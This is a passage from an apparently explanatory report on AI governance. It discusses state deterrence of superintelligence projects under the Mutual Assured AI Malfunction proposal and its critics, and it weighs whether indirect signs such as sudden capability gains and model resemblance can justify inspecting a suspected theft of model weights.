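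### Suspicion as a reason for sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a much more forceful response in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter such attempts.

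Under MAIM, a government would sabotage a rival's AI project because it was dangerous, so it wouldn't need to know whether the rival had stolen the model or built it, only how far the rival had got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar arrangement and concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. If the rival ran a copy on sixteen hidden chips, the government could do neither.

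AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how misreading the signs could start a conflict. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also overlook an advance in methods that needs few chips, and the commentary cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials. It also warns that spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the search for evidence could itself raise tensions.

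Other critics share the worry about visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the plan's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would see a rival's progress clearly enough to recognise the critical moment. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the plan for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their objections included the danger of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, according to Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

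In that reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the problem to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that gradually stronger responses, along with talks and inspections, would make a mistaken attack less likely than leaving each state to act on its fears. They also think vague red lines can deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

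*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that frontier AI development is hard to hide because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to conceal easily underground. This argument is stronger for large training projects than for stolen weights, because a state that has stolen a finished model can run it without hardware on that scale. The state would need a large cluster if it used the model to develop a better one, and the paper's deterrence proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is aimed mainly at that kind of project.

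Hendrycks and Khoja also mention theft as an alternative to war. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, punishing every suspected theft with force could cause the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

More recent RAND work recommends policies that depend less on judging a rival's progress correctly. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI industry resilient, so that a rival's lead would be less dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Better defences are useful whether the rival stole, distilled or built its model, so a government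 can start on them before analysts agree on which it did.

### Are the signs good enough to start an inspection?

Indirect signs can be useful because an inspection doesn't have to begin with proof. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The commentary on MIRI's draft treaty gives two examples, Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium. In Iran's case, governments shared satellite images and documents that helped inspectors. In North Korea's, intelligence led inspectors to demand a special inspection, which the country refused.

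Even weak signs can help inspectors find many more thefts with a limited number of inspections. In the table of 1,000 imaginary models, about 54 had both a sudden gain and a match, and 24 of those were stolen. If inspectors could always recognise stolen weights on site, they would find about nine thefts by inspecting 20 models from that group, compared with two by inspecting 20 chosen at random from all 1,000.

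That advantage depends on theft being fairly common. If only one model in 1,000 were stolen, and the signs were just as informative, the chance of theft after seeing both signs would be 0.7%. Twenty inspections a year would then find about one theft every seven years. The other inspections would expose innocent companies' secrets to foreign inspectors, and some governments might request inspections to get those secrets.

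Critics of indirect signs can also argue that distillation is now too common for a resemblance between models to identify a particular suspect. If most of a country's leading laboratories distil the same American models, most of them may show sudden gains and behave like those models. A rule that treated those signs as grounds for inspection would then justify inspecting most of those laboratories.

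Inspectors also need to know where to search. A suspicious chatbot has a known maker with offices and training records, but a cyberattack or a set of fake accounts may point to a spy service without showing which of its buildings holds the servers. By the time inspectors arrived, somebody might have wiped the chips and hidden the drive holding the weights. Searching people at the gate would help only if the drive was still inside.

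The two sides disagree less about easier follow-up checks. When a weather plane picked up radioactive dust in 1949, the 111 earlier false alarms were no reason to ignore it, because sending more planes was easy. A developer can follow up a match just as easily by asking the product different questions, testing models it has distilled itself and searching its own records for a leak. If the signs hold up, it can ask the rival to show a neutral examiner its training records and earlier versions of its model. An honest company might still refuse to protect its methods by declining the request. But an analyst who found the original's unpublished tokenizer or a strong trace of its training order would have a much better reason to demand an inspection than one who found only a sudden improvement and a familiar style.
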